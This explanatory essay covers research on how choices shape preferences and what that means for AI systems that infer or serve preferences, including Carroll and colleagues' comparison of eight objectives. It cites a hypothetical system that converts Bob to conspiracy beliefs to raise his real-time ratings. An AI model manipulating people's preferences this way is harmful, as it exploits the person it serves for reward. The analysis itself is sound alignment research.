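A tendency to repeat choices can look like the same bias. Someone who keeps pressing the left button out of habit will seem to be ignoring bad results. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) used a model that allowed for both habit and biased learning to reanalyse nine experiments with 363 people. Allowing for habit reduced the estimated bias, but it remained clear when the researchers combined the experiments.

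Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, then showed that such a model can fail to separate biased learning from a tendency to repeat choices. They simulated people, each based on a real participant, who learned equally from good and bad results but tended to repeat themselves. When they fitted the model to these simulated choices, it wrongly detected biased learning in nearly all of the ten experiments. Using a stricter test, they found that some of the published evidence was fragile, though the bias was still significant across the experiments as a whole. This matters for inferring preferences because someone who takes apples only out of habit may not value them any more than before, and might be just as happy with pears.

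### What data could separate the explanations

In a simple model of changing preferences, each choice raises the value of the chosen option and lowers that of the rejected one, both by δ. Suppose someone is initially indifferent between apples and pears, and δ is 0.5 in units of β times value. They are equally likely to take either fruit first. If they take an apple, the probability that they take another rises to 73 per cent, then to 88 per cent after two apples. About 60 per cent of people like this will take the same fruit five times in a row, compared with 6 per cent of people who stay indifferent.

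A learner that assumes preferences are fixed will treat a person's choosing apples five times as overwhelming evidence that they always preferred apples. The person does prefer apples now, but did not at the start. If they had happened to take a pear on the first day, the same learner would probably have inferred a lasting preference for pears with equal confidence.

A record of choices may be unable to reveal the difference, however long it is. Suppose that a person who has taken a apples in n choices takes another with probability

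(a + 1) / (n + 2).

People in the first population are equally likely to take an apple or a pear at first, and each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. In a second hypothetical population, each person has a fixed probability of taking an apple, and all probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common. If we have seen one of these people take an apple in *a* of *n* choices, the probability that they take one next time is (*a* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the same as in the first population. Each sequence of choices is therefore as common in one population as in the other. For example, an apple, an apple and then a pear has a probability of 1/12 in both.

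Other kinds of change can be detected in the choices. If a preference is fixed and each choice is independent, choices a minute apart should agree as often as choices an hour apart. If the closer ones agree more often, something has changed, but the change could be in the person's appetite rather than an effect of choosing.

An experiment can test the effect of choosing more directly by letting chance determine what people choose. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe a design that does this without deceiving anyone. Applied to fruit, it would start with an apple and a pear that someone rated equally. A coin toss decides which of them the experimenter offers alongside something the person dislikes, and which alongside something they love. The person chooses freely from both pairs, but will almost certainly take the first fruit and reject the second. If they later rate the first one higher, an existing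 preference can't explain it, because the coin toss did not depend on their tastes. Experiments of this kind also found that choosing changes preferences. (An apple might still look better after being next to something unpleasant, whether or not the person had to choose.)

Some IRL methods already allow rewards to change over time. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows down the possible reward histories by assuming, for example, that the reward function switches as few times as possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses an algorithm with a constant step size to track a reward that jumps, and its analysis models the jumps as a separate random process. Measuring how a learner's questions affect people requires a model in which people's choices cause the change.

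Kanwal and Tran go further by treating any attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form. Under the simple model above, asking an indifferent person to choose between apples and pears five times would usually leave them with a clear favourite. Information gain includes no penalty for this change.

### Which preference to serve

If someone had no preference, took an apple by chance and now prefers apples, a robot that shops for them should buy apples, because this pleases them now and their earlier self would not have minded. The decision is harder when the person's earlier and later preferences conflict.

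In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study cases where an AI system changes a person's preferences. They extend the Markov decision process with a variable θ, which stands for everything that affects how a person judges outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. If each rating is counted as Bob gives it at the time, the total is positive by the third round, so a system that maximizes this total converts him.

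Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's reward, as the person judges it at the time | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | All rewards, as the person judges them at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | All rewards, as the person judged them at the start | It can lock in old preferences |
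| Natural shifts reward | All rewards, as judged by the person they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause unwanted change |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but without altering how the person would have developed | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The next reward only | Some harmful influence, such as clickbait, pays off immediately |
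| Privileged reward | All rewards, according to one standard that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose the standard |
| Unambiguous benefit | Outcomes that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as having no system | Often only inaction qualifies |

Serving a person's initial preference can be unsafe. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preference would persuade him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he became. Acting on his preference changes it, as in the free-choice experiment, but in the opposite direction.

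Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every version of the person's preferences and how its actions would change them. Since they find no satisfactory objective even then, better inference alone can't solve the problem. They are cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

Kanwal and Tran more recently proposed judging how preferences develop. They want AI systems to keep that development coherent and well informed, protect it from manipulation, and ensure that people endorse it on reflection. Unlike a rule against all influence, this would allow a teacher or a therapist to change someone's preferences. But endorsement is weak evidence if the change shaped the person who gives it, since Bob the conspiracy theorist would also endorse what happened to him.

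It might help to ask people beforehand. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to meta-preferences, which are about what a person wants their own preferences to be, and to preferences about how those preferences form. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request expresses a meta-preference, which seems a good reason to refuse the second. But Franklin and colleagues caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference, and Alice may have changed her mind about her diet for good reasons. The assistant would have to work out how much each request mattered to her and why she made the second.
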